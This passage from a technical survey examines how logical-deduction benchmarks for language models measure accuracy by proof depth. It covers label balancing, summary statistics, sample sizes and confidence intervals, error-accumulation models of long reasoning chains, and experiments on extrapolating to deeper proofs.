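Scores below chance also make averages hard to interpret. The depth-1 model's average of 47.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing, even though the model is nearly perfect at two of the six depths. A model that did equally well at those two depths and guessed at random on the other four would average 66.5% without being able to prove anything more.

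### Balancing depth within each label

If the mix of labels changes with depth, a model can score well by learning which answer goes with which depth. Balancing the labels separately at every depth prevents this. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gives results for each label, which make it clear when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to almost everything. It scored 99.7% and 87.8% on the two groups of questions where "yes" was correct, and 16.0% and 3.0% on the two where "no" was. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, which could be mistaken for weak reasoning.

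If the share of each label varies with depth, the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer will also vary with depth. This happens on ProofWriter with a model that always answers "unknown".

Equal numbers of provable and unprovable items at each depth are enough only if depth means the same thing for both. It may not, because backward and forward counts can differ widely for unprovable items. Suppose a test has 100 provable and 100 unprovable items, all labelled "depth 6". In every provable item, the rules keep yielding new facts until the sixth round. The unprovable items were labelled by backward search, and in 80 of them the rules yield nothing new after the second round. A model that answers "provable" whenever a third round yields new facts, and "unprovable" otherwise, will be right on all 100 provable items and 80 of the unprovable ones, or 90% in total, without looking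 at the query.

Vompa and Tammet found this kind of skew in randomly generated problems with unprovable items balanced by backward depth, a convention they trace to Zhang and colleagues. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), for instance, had already kept the backward definition for false queries when it added proof steps to the 840,000 problems in the existing SimpleLogic dataset.

Vompa and Tammet fixed this by measuring depth forward for both provable and unprovable items, then balancing the items across seven depths (0 to 6) and two labels, which makes 14 cells. They generated problems and discarded the surplus until every cell held 50,000 items for training and another 500 for evaluation. Exactly half of the items at each depth are provable, so a model that knows only the depth can't predict the label better than chance.

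Other clues to the label remain after this. In the same random problems, the number of rules that conclude the queried statement still had a correlation of 0.49 with the label, because a statement with more such rules is more likely to have a proof. Vompa and Tammet therefore added an altered copy of each problem, with the opposite label but nearly the same surface statistics. To make a provable item unprovable, for example, they removed a rule that the proof needed and usually added another with the same conclusion but unusable conditions. In the combined data, the correlation fell to 0.13. They acknowledge that a model might still learn to tell the copies from the originals and treat the two differently.

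### Five ways to reduce a curve to one number

Pooled and depth-balanced accuracy are the most common summaries, but researchers also use harmonic means, areas and thresholds. Here are all of them for the same two RuleTaker models.

| Summary | Depth-1 model | Depth-2 model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 63.5% | 83.9% |
| Depth-balanced accuracy | 47.1% | 74.9% |
| Harmonic mean over depths | 23.1% | 63.7% |
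| Area under the curve, divided by its width | 45.3% | 76.1% |
| First depth below 50% | 2 | 4 |
| First depth below 75% | 2 | 3 |

The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A low score has a large reciprocal, so one bad result lowers the mean more than one good result can raise it. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) use it in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* to combine scores from 23 reasoning tasks because they want a model to be competent at all of them, and an ordinary average lets high scores on some tasks make up for failures on others. The best general-purpose model they tested scored 23.9% when they pooled all the questions and 9.8% by harmonic mean. DeepSeek R1, a model specialized for reasoning, beat every general-purpose model on the pooled score but fell behind two of them by harmonic mean.

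R1 scored zero on two tasks, and zero has no reciprocal, so Kazemi and colleagues add 1 percentage point to every accuracy before taking reciprocals. Those two tasks supply 59% of the sum of reciprocals that determines R1's overall score of 6.8%. Adding 0.1 points instead would have given a score of about 1.1%, so the score depends too much on an arbitrary constant.

The case for the harmonic mean is weaker for depth curves. Requiring competence at every task on a list is reasonable, but every model fails at some depth if the test goes deep enough. When failure means near-zero accuracy, the deepest items almost entirely determine the harmonic mean.

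The area under the accuracy curve is less sensitive to how deep the test goes. Zhou and colleagues use it to summarize accuracy over rising numbers of operations, and by this measure DeepSeek R1 did nearly four times as well as the best earlier models. If a model is perfect up to 12 operations and always wrong beyond that, the area is about 12, so it can be read as the number of steps the model manages. Adding deeper items doesn't change this area, but it lowers an average over depths. This depends on the model scoring zero at depths it can't handle, as it nearly does when the answer is a number. On yes/no items, a model that guesses gains half a unit of area for every depth added. Dividing the area by the range of depths, as in the table, removes that growth, but the result is then almost the same as the depth-balanced average.

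### Thresholds and the problem of chance

A threshold depth is the easiest summary to explain. In *When Reasoning Collapses*, Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) define a model's "collapse depth" as the first depth at which its accuracy is below 50%, and apply this measure to CLUTRR and ProofWriter. A score of 50% is well above chance on CLUTRR, where the answer is one of many family relations, but equal to chance on a test where the only answers are true and false.

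A model that guesses on every item of a yes/no test with 20 items per depth has a 41% chance of scoring below 50% at any one depth, so it may well "collapse" at depth 1. It may also last until depth 3, and it has a 7% chance of getting through five depths without collapsing. Adding more items per depth doesn't solve the problem, because a guessing model's accuracy will still land just above or below 50% by luck. The depth-1 RuleTaker model falls clearly below 50% at depth 2 only because of its systematic mistake. If it had guessed instead, its ability would have been the same, but it could have fallen below 50% later or never.

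A better threshold is halfway between chance and a perfect score, which is 75% for two balanced labels and 67% for three. Rescaling accuracy to (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) puts this threshold at 0.5 for any number of labels, since guessing then scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1. With the 75% threshold, the depth-2 model fails at depth 3 instead of depth 4.

Researchers should check the scoring program before drawing conclusions about reasoning from very low scores. Ikramullah and colleagues report that GPT-5, when asked to reason before answering, fell from 20% at depth 1 of ProofWriter to 0% by depth 4, while its direct answers at depth 4 were 90% correct. Two other models scored 0% at nearly every depth they report, with or without reasoning. Someone guessing at random would get 20 yes/no items in a row wrong only about once in a million attempts. Ikramullah and colleagues blame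 systematic weaknesses in reasoning, but an answer format that the scoring program couldn't read seems more likely. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) report that GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller version, got 96.0% of ProofWriter items right with short written reasoning. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a scoring error of this kind in an early version of its own scorer, which gave one model 0% because it required a line break after each answer.

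### What equal weights leave open

Depth-balanced accuracy corrects for differences in the number of items at each depth, but it still depends on the range of depths the designer chooses.

| Depths included | Depth-1 model | Depth-2 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 0 to 2 | 78.6% | 99.2% |
| 0 to 3 | 64.7% | 92.2% |
| 0 to 5 | 47.1% | 74.9% |
| 1 to 5 | 36.5% | 69.9% |

On a test that stopped at depth 1, the two models would get the same score. Leaving out depth 0 lowers the depth-1 model's score by another ten points. A depth-balanced score is therefore nearly meaningless unless the range of depths is reported with it, and scores from tests with different ranges can't be compared.

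Equal weights don't match real use either. Suppose 60% of a user's questions to the depth-1 model need no inference, 30% need one step and 10% need two. The user would see an accuracy of 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 99.0 + 0.1 × 36.8, or 93.4%, almost twice the depth-balanced figure. Someone who needs five-step proofs would see 12.3%. Neither user could have predicted their accuracy from the pooled or the balanced score. If a benchmark publishes the accuracy at each depth, users can apply their own weights.

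Balancing also depends on the depth labels being accurate. If problems labeled depth 5 need only about two particular steps, as Juran and colleagues found in FLD×2, then including the same number of problems at each labeled depth doesn't balance the test by the number of steps required.

### How many items each depth needs

Splitting a test by depth leaves fewer items for estimating accuracy at each depth. With 20 items at one depth, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 100% about one time in eight. A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies compatible with the measured score.

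The textbook formula takes the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It breaks down here, because at 100% the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy p instead of from the measured one. With n items and a perfect score, p stays in the interval as long as

1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

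Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 3.84p / n, and so p ≥ n / (n + 3.84). For 20 items the lower limit is 20 / 23.84, or 84%. The same method gives the other intervals below.

| Items at one depth | All correct | 80% correct | 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84–100% | 58–92% | 30–70% |
| 40 | 91–100% | 65–90% | 35–65% |
| 200 | 98–100% | 74–85% | 43–57% |

With 20 items per depth, a drop in accuracy from 100% to 80% between neighboring depths could be due to chance. The drop amounts to four errors, and if both depths were equally hard, all four would still land at the same depth about one time in nine. With 200 items per depth, the same drop would almost certainly be real. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within five points either way takes about 385 items at that depth. Vompa and Tammet set aside 500 per cell, which is enough. *When Reasoning Collapses* uses 100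 items per dataset, or 20 for each of five depths, which is well short of that number.

Small samples of GSM8K show the trade-off between balancing depths and measuring accuracy precisely. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* uses 45 questions, 15 each for two to three steps, four to five steps, and six to eleven steps. With only 15 questions in a group, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 80%. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) uses a sample of 56 that keeps the original proportions and includes every number of steps at least once. GSM8K has only one test question with 11 steps, so the deepest level in this sample consists of that one question.

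Giving each depth group equal weight amplifies the noise from small groups. Han and colleagues compared the language model Mistral-7B at full precision with a version compressed to four bits per number. With all GSM8K groups pooled, the full-precision model leads by 3.4 points, 43.1% to 39.7%. On the 30 longest problems, it solved two and the compressed version solved four. Han and colleagues rightly mark that group as too small to interpret, since the 95% intervals are 2–21% and 5–30%. Weighting their four groups equally would give those 30 problems a quarter of the total weight, so each would count 22 times as much as a problem with three or four steps. The full-precision model's lead would shrink to 0.2 points, 31.4% to 31.2%.

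Testing two systems on the same items makes it easier to tell which is better. The comparison then depends only on the items that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Canoğlu and Qara use such paired tests because their four benchmarks have only 182 to 225 items each. On ProofWriter, their method trailed the strongest alternative by an average of 0.4 points over five models, with a 95% interval from 1.2 points behind to 0.4 ahead. That is quite precise for 225 items, but it applies to the whole set. If those items were spread evenly over six depths, each depth would have fewer than 40.

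Confidence intervals for single depths also assume that the items are independent, which is often false. In DMax, up to 24 questions share one set of facts and rules, so a model that misreads a rule may get several of them wrong, and the true uncertainty is larger than intervals based on the item counts show. The number of depths matters too. With ten depths and a separate 95% interval for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true accuracy, so a single dip at depth 7, for example, is weak evidence that anything special happens there.

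## What theory predicts about accuracy on long chains

The simplest explanation of a falling depth curve is that every step carries a small risk of error, and longer chains have more steps that can go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one wrong step ruins the answer, it completes N steps with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces a pessimistic version of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others. In that version, every token has some chance of being wrong, so long outputs are bound to fail.

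### A constant error rate

The horizon is the depth at which accuracy falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^N = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

N = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99, the 50% horizon is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693 steps. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

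| Per-step accuracy | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 20 steps | Accuracy at 100 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 | 223 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula and reach the optimistic conclusion that progress that looks negligible on short tasks can multiply the length of task a model completes. (A different Sinha led the CLUTRR paper.) At 5 steps, the models in the last two rows differ by about nine errors in 200 items, while at 100 steps one fails most of the time and the other rarely does. If the formula is roughly right, this is a strong reason to test at depths well beyond those of RuleTaker or PrOntoQA.

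Per-step accuracy, p, here means the probability that a model gets the next step right when all earlier steps were right. Multiplying these probabilities is exact even if errors are not independent, because a chain fails at its first error and later steps don't change the result. Researchers usually say the formula assumes independent errors, but under this definition it assumes only that p is the same at every step, that the model never recovers from an error, and that all items are equally hard.

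In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fit a single p to each model and task, defining p as accuracy from a correct state. They warn that p^N overestimates accuracy because an early error corrupts later steps, but this doesn't follow from their definition, which already excludes steps after an error. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *The Deterministic Horizon* that errors do cluster, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If a researcher estimates p from all steps, including those that follow an error, this clustering makes the estimate too low, and p^N understates how often a chain is free of errors.

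### When a failed chain still scores

On a yes/no item, a model whose reasoning has gone wrong can still guess the right answer. If every failed chain ends in a fair guess, accuracy is p^N + 0.5 × (1 − p^N), which simplifies to

0.5 + 0.5p^N.

With p = 0.99, accuracy falls to 75% at 69 steps and never drops below 50%. Rescaling for chance, as described earlier, turns this curve back into p^N.

Ignoring the floor set by guessing makes a model look much better than it is. A model with per-step accuracy p = 0.9 completes 35% of ten-step chains but scores 67% on yes/no items, because guessing gets half of the rest right. Treating that 67% as p^10 gives p = 0.96, which puts the per-step error rate at 4% instead of 10%.

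A model may answer "unprovable" whenever its chain fails, instead of guessing. Its accuracy on provable items is then p^N, which falls toward zero as N grows, while it gets the unprovable items right. With equal numbers of both, its average accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5p^N, the same as if it had guessed. Only separate scores for each label show whether the model is guessing or answering "unprovable" by default.

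### Errors that grow with position

Per-step accuracy may also fall as the chain gets longer. Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises in a straight line, so that at step d it is

ε₀ + γd / L.

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how fast errors grow, and L is the number of steps over which the model can reliably use its own earlier work. Accuracy data can determine only the ratio γ/L, so they assume L is 150 steps. For OpenAI's GPT-4o they estimate ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001, which gives an error rate of 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30.

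Adding up the error rates over N steps gives Nε₀ + (γ/L) × N(N + 1)/2. Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the probability of an error-free chain is at most

exp(−Nε₀ − (γ/L) × N(N + 1)/2).

The term with N² makes accuracy fall faster and faster. At 30 steps, treating N(N + 1) as N², the exponent is −0.60 − 0.45, which gives 35%. GPT-4o scored 34%. Setting the expression equal to 0.5 and solving the quadratic equation, with g short for γ/L, gives the horizon:

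N = (−ε₀ + √(ε₀² + 2g × ln 2)) / g.

For GPT-4o this is 22.3 steps. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, the horizon would have been about 35.

The main data come from puzzles in which a model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 elements into another by swapping neighbors, writing out the list after every swap. Depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. Across twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% at depths from 19 (Qwen-2.5-7B) to 31 (o3-mini), a range Guo and colleagues call the deterministic horizon. GPT-4o's results fit a rising error rate clearly better than a constant one.

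They also gave the models a program that solves the puzzles. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models scored 17–42% alone and 76–94% with the solver. This is a good reason to use a solver where one exists, but it doesn't help explain why the models fail without one. The prompt told the models to pass the start and target to the solver, which returned the solution, so they would have done better whatever caused their own errors.

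Guo and colleagues attribute the horizon to the models' architecture, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They derive a limit on how much information one layer can read. With their estimates for GPT-4o, the limit is about 18,425 bits, while an ordering of 16 elements takes only 44, and they accept that this limit isn't what stops the models. They think the more likely cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier text, which becomes more spread out as the chain grows. By their calculation, the spreading they measured accounts for about 11% of the growth in errors, and they did not measure what causes the rest. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy beyond 20 swaps by only 0.9 points. They interpret this as a ceiling that training can't raise, though they acknowledge that they tried only one small model.

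Several other limits that they state affect the horizon itself:

- They estimated the error rates from the accuracy curve, not by checking individual steps.
- The starting error rate depends on how the prompt is worded, so the horizons indicate a rough range for each model.
- Deeper puzzles use longer lists, so the number of steps and the amount to keep track of grow together. Two other tasks that keep them apart gave similar horizons.
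- A cap of 8,192 tokens on visible output may have cut off some of the longest attempts.
- The equation applies to tasks in which the model must track an exact state and any slip is fatal.

The results also contain a discrepancy. Llama-3.3-70B has a horizon of 28 and GPT-4o only 22, yet Llama solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%). Given the number of puzzles at each depth, even the steepest curve the equation allows for a horizon of 28 would put Llama at about 38%. Either its accuracy falls much more sharply soon after 28 steps than the equation predicts, or one of the figures is wrong.

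The range of 19 to 31 steps is therefore best read as specific to these puzzles and these models, all from 2025 or earlier. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one response on an easier task, which involved looking up numbers in a table and keeping a running total.

### Errors that the model repairs

Models that reason at length often correct their own errors, and the effect on the accuracy curve depends on when they do it. If a model fixes a fixed share of its errors before they affect later steps, the result is a higher per-step accuracy, p. A model with p = 0.99 that immediately fixes nine out of ten errors behaves like one with p = 0.999. Its horizon, the chain length at which it succeeds half the time, grows from 69 to 693 steps, and the curve keeps its shape.

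Later repairs change the shape. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model on the wrong track finds its way back with probability r. After N steps it is on the right track with probability

r / (e + r) + e / (e + r) × (1 − e − r)^N.

As the chain gets longer, the second part shrinks to nothing, so accuracy levels off at r / (e + r), where e is the error rate and r is the repair rate. With an error rate of 1% and a repair rate of 10%, accuracy levels off at 91%, so there is no 50% horizon. Even infrequent repairs keep accuracy above 50% at any length, as long as the repair rate is higher than the error rate.

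The argument that long outputs are bound to fail puts their accuracy at p^N, where p is the chance that each token is correct and N is the number of tokens. Its weakest point is the assumption that every token carries the same risk and no error is repaired. *Beyond Exponential Decay* calls self-correction routine and adds that errors are concentrated in a small share of "key" tokens. If only ten tokens out of 100 carried a 1% risk of error, and the rest none, the output would be correct 90% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 carried that risk. The paper argues that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so accuracy falls far more gently than p^N. This may hold for ordinary prose, but it is less convincing for deduction. A problem with 100 mandatory steps has at least 100 places where an error is fatal unless the model repairs it, so the number of key tokens grows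 in proportion to depth and accuracy again falls exponentially.

Models may also fail to correct their mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that models answering without a chain of thought made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, while models trained to reason at length largely avoided this.

### Items of unequal difficulty

Even if p stays constant within every chain, it may differ between items. Suppose a model never fails on half of the items and has p = 0.8 on the other half. Its accuracy at N steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^N, which is 55% at 10 steps and 51% at 20. A researcher who fitted a single p to the 10-step accuracy would get 0.943 and predict 31% at 20 steps, which is 20 points too low.

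Each added step reduces overall accuracy by a smaller proportion, because the hard items fail early and the easy ones make up more and more of the successes. Going from no steps to one multiplies overall accuracy by 0.90, going from 10 to 11 multiplies it by 0.98, and going from 20 to 21 multiplies it by 0.998. The same researcher might mistake these ratios for per-step accuracy and conclude that the model gets better as it goes along, although no item has become easier.

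*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through many actions. It measured the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and found the length at which each agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time would explain the results well. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

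Under this explanation, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon, whatever the value of p. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long, which means that success falls more quickly on short tasks and more slowly on long ones than a constant error rate predicts. An error rate that grows with position would instead raise the ratio, to 0.41 with the estimates for GPT-4o in *The Deterministic Horizon*.

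According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task, and Ord concluded from them that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. The paper objects that results from many different tasks can't show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks gives the same pattern. Ord had made the same point in a 2025 footnote. The objection applies equally to a benchmark sorted by inference depth, where each depth has its own set of items.

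### A separate limit on direct answers

So far the model has taken its steps one after another, as it does in a chain of thought, but a direct answer comes from a single pass through the network. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another in one pass. This limit stays the same for longer problems, although each layer has more to process.

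Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the input can solve in one pass only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits that can count and take majority votes, and whose width grows less than exponentially with the input. They see this limit as a consequence of the design that makes transformers fast to train, because a computation that runs almost entirely in parallel has little room for steps that depend on earlier results.

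Two kinds of deduction seem to lie outside TC⁰. The first is chaining rules of the form "if A then B", which is equivalent to finding a path through a network of one-way links. The second, known as Horn-clause satisfiability, allows rules with several conditions, such as "anyone both big and young is quiet". Path-finding is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, and Horn-clause satisfiability is among the hardest in P, the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input size. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that neither class fits inside TC⁰. If one did, the corresponding limit would disappear.

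Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing is needed for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not path-finding |
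| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading the input once |
| About n² | Path-finding as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, including Horn-clause satisfiability |

The entry for log n depends on further conjectures of the same kind. The positive results show that suitable weights exist for slightly idealized transformers. They don't show that training would find those weights, or that the trained model would make no mistakes. A model with enough room to write out its steps can still have accuracy that falls as p^N.

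The limit on direct answers also gives no depth at which they must fail, because it applies to problems that grow without end, and every benchmark has a longest problem. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how large a problem a fixed number of layers can handle. With 32 layers, as in the smaller Llama 3.1 model, a transformer can in principle find paths in networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, as in a larger one, it can do so in networks of up to 2.1 billion points.

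The number of points grows so quickly because the layers can merge neighboring links, as hypothetical syllogism does, halving the chain with each round instead of following it link by link. Rules with several conditions probably need more layers, because a general method that handled them in so few would mean that every problem in P has a very fast parallel solution, which complexity theorists doubt.

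A proof that a transformer can't solve every case also doesn't show how often it fails. *Ceiling of a Task* sorts problems into three kinds: those where a single pass must fail on some inputs, those where it must fail on a fixed share of inputs, and those where it can do no better than guess. On the first kind, a model could answer directly and still score close to 100% on a benchmark. The rotation task described earlier is of the third kind. Most deduction benchmarks haven't been classified this way, so nobody knows the best possible score for direct answers on them.

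For direct answers, the theory suggests that accuracy should hold up to some depth and then fall, and that this depth should be greater in models with more layers. p^N is the wrong starting point here because the model doesn't produce one step at a time. *Ceiling of a Task* reports the predicted pattern in small transformers trained on multi-step tasks. Vompa and Tammet found that extra layers brought direct answers close to the accuracy of written reasoning, though not on problems deeper than those in training.

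### Arguments that collapse is unavoidable

Some papers from 2026 derive a length beyond which even written reasoning must break down. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) tracks a model's "decision advantage", which is the probability of the correct conclusion minus the probability of its opposite, given the model's current state. According to the theorem, this advantage shrinks at least as fast as η^N, where η is a number below 1, so it must eventually fall below any threshold.

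For a yes/no question, this is equivalent to the curve with a guessing floor. If accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5p^N, the probability of being wrong is 0.5 − 0.5p^N, and the difference is p^N. Liao's η corresponds to p, so the difference declines exponentially if η is below 1. The paper explicitly assumes this rather than deriving it, and gives no general value for η. At 0.99 the difference would halve in 69 steps, and at 0.9999 in about 6,900.

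There is good reason to doubt the assumption that random noise gradually erases the difference between a state that leads to the right answer and one that doesn't. A model writing a chain of thought can still read the original problem and everything it has written since. As long as all of this text fits into the model's context window, the information needed to tell right from wrong is still there. Whether the model uses that information depends on how well it reads, which has to be measured. The theorem also excludes backtracking, which reasoning models often do. Liao accepts that long reasoning remains possible if the model works in shorter segments and consolidates its results in between.

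Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Limited Reasoning Space*. Whereas Liao assumes that noise makes different states more and more alike, they assume that small deviations from the correct path grow. In their model, each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor ρ and adds new noise. If ρ is above 1, the total deviation grows exponentially, so any given tolerance implies a maximum chain length.

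The result depends on ρ being above 1, which they describe as typical of complex tasks but don't prove. With ρ = 1.1, the accumulated noise after 50 steps is about 65,000 times the noise from a single step. With ρ = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times the single-step noise, and a model that could tolerate that much would have no maximum chain length.

The idea that deviation grows smoothly also fits written deduction poorly. When a model writes "Bob is rough", the sentence is either right or wrong. If it is right, any slight deviation in the model's internal numbers leaves no trace in the text, and the next step can start from a correct sentence. The paper's own remedy also suggests that the limit would apply to one way of running the model rather than to the model itself. When uncertainty builds up, the system has the same model summarize its progress, discards the intermediate steps and continues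 from the summary.

Each derivation shows that accuracy must eventually fall if errors accumulate in a certain way and nothing corrects them, which p^N already implied. Neither shows that collapse is unavoidable in practice. That depends on how quickly errors accumulate and how often models correct them, which have to be measured in experiments.

### What the shape of a curve can distinguish

These explanations predict different curves, and some of the differences are large. The table compares three curves that nearly coincide at 10 steps.

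| Steps | Constant error rate, fitted at 10 steps | Error rate of 1% at the first step, 2% at the second, and so on | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 86% | 66% |
| 10 | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| 20 | 31% | 10% | 51% |
| 40 | 9% | Under 0.1% | 50% |

A hundred items at 20 steps would be enough to distinguish these easily. The differences are even clearer when the logarithm of accuracy is plotted against depth, because a constant error rate then gives a straight line, a rising error rate gives a curve that bends downward, and the last curve flattens out.

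Mixing items that each have a constant error rate can only flatten the line, because the hard items drop out first. If the line bends downward instead, something must get worse with depth. That could be the model's per-step accuracy, but it could also be a cap on output length, harder steps in deeper items, or, for direct answers, too few layers.

The cause of a curve that levels off is much harder to identify. The formula 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^N describes the model that never fails on half of the items and has p = 0.8 on the rest. It also describes a model that has p = 0.8 on every yes/no item and guesses when it fails, and a model that has a 10% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance of recovering at each step. All three have the same expected accuracy at every depth, so measuring accuracy on more items would not distinguish them.

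Other evidence can separate the effects of uneven item difficulty, guessing and error repair. Suppose a researcher runs every ten-step item twice. If half of the items are easy and the rest hard, the model will be right both times on 51% of them, because it succeeds on the same items again. If all items are equally hard and the two runs are independent, it will be right both times on only 31%. Using questions with many possible answers removes most of the benefit of guessing, and checking the written steps shows whether the model repaired its errors.

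A straight line on a log plot of accuracy is ambiguous too, because a mixture of easy and hard items can cancel out an error rate that rises with position. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes for 36 combinations of model and task: a geometric decline like p^N, a straight-line decline in accuracy, and a threshold. The geometric form fitted best in 28 cases. In the other eight, accuracy dropped sharply at a threshold, with strong models staying near perfect up to a critical length. This supports p^N as a description of most of these curves, but doesn't show that the error rate was constant within each task.

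A good fit to p^N does not show that a model takes N steps. If a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of one-step items, 81% of two-step items and so on, a model that relies on it will produce the same accuracy curve as one that works through every step with 90% accuracy per step.

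## Experiments that train on short proofs and test on longer ones

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial language model was trained on, so a high score on ten-step problems may only mean that the model was trained on problems of that length. Researchers can rule this out by training a model themselves on problems up to a chosen depth and testing it on deeper ones. Accuracy on the deeper problems measures depth extrapolation.

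Suppose a model trains on problems like the one about Bob, with at most three steps. It may learn to apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the known facts and repeat. That procedure also works for six steps. If the model instead learns separate patterns for one, two and three steps, it should fail at four. Success beyond the training depths is therefore evidence of a reusable procedure, provided no shortcut works on both shallow and deep problems. For example, if provable statements appear in more rules than unprovable statements do at every depth, a model that only counts how many rules mention a statement will also do well at six steps.

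Failure on longer proofs is also ambiguous, because a model may have learned the right procedure and still fail. The deeper problem may need more layers than the model has, as the theory of direct answers predicts, or a longer text than the model has ever had to write.

### RuleTaker's model at depths 4 and 5

In an early experiment of this kind, Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa on queries up to depth 3. It then answered 98.8% of depth-4 queries and 97.6% of depth-5 queries correctly. A model trained on every depth up to 5 scored 99.2% and 99.8%, so leaving the two deepest levels out of training lowered accuracy by only 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points.

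The mix of provable and unprovable items at depth 5 doesn't explain this result. If about 84% of the items are provable, as estimated earlier, a model that treated every query as provable would score about 84%. An accuracy of 97.6% on 2,003 items means about 48 errors. Even if all of these errors were on unprovable items, the model would have got about 85% of the unprovable items right.

The depth-2 model got fewer than half of the items right at the same two depths, so training on one more level raised accuracy from below 50% to near-perfect. Perhaps the model had to learn something general to solve three-step problems. But the depth-3 training problems probably also resembled the deep test problems in other ways, such as how densely the rules connect, because every set of facts and rules had to support at least one three-step conclusion.

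The trained models also scored over 90% on five of six variants of two rule sets that other people had written by hand rather than with the generator. On problems that crowdworkers had paraphrased into more natural English, the best model scored 66% without further training. Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can serve as limited "soft theorem provers".

### The same logic from a different generator

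RuleTaker's shallow training problems and deep test problems came from the same generator, so any quirk of that generator could appear at every depth. Zhang and colleagues showed how much such quirks can matter. According to Juran and colleagues' summary, BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, learned to solve one generator's problems but failed on another's, although both used the same logic.

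*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* describes two of Zhang and colleagues' generators. The random-rules generator draws facts, rules and a query at random, then works out what follows from them. The labels-first generator arranges the statements in levels and labels each one true or false, then writes rules that agree with the labels and adds distractors. A model that applies rules correctly should be able to solve problems from either generator, whichever one it was trained on.

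A model that relies on surface cues from the random-rules problems will have trouble with the labels-first ones, because the cues differ. The number of rules that conclude the query is a useful cue in the random-rules problems, but its correlation with provability is only 0.09 in the labels-first ones. The correlation for the ratio of rules to facts changes direction, from −0.14 to 0.44, so a model that had learned to associate many rules per fact with "unprovable" would be systematically misled.

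Vompa and Tammet repeated this kind of transfer test with small transformers, and their results show why depth extrapolation within one generator is weak evidence. Their plainest eight-layer model, which answered directly, was trained on random-rules problems up to depth 6. It scored 77.1% on random-rules problems of depth 7 to 12, which suggests partial extrapolation, but only 56.8% on labels-first problems no deeper than those in its training, where guessing would be expected to score 50%.

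RuleTaker's result therefore shows only that the model could handle deeper problems from the generator it had trained on. The model may have chained rules, or it may have used cues that remain in deeper problems, and a test within one generator can't distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues' finding doesn't prove that RuleTaker's model used such cues, since they tested a different model on different problems.

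### Familiar depths, unfamiliar words

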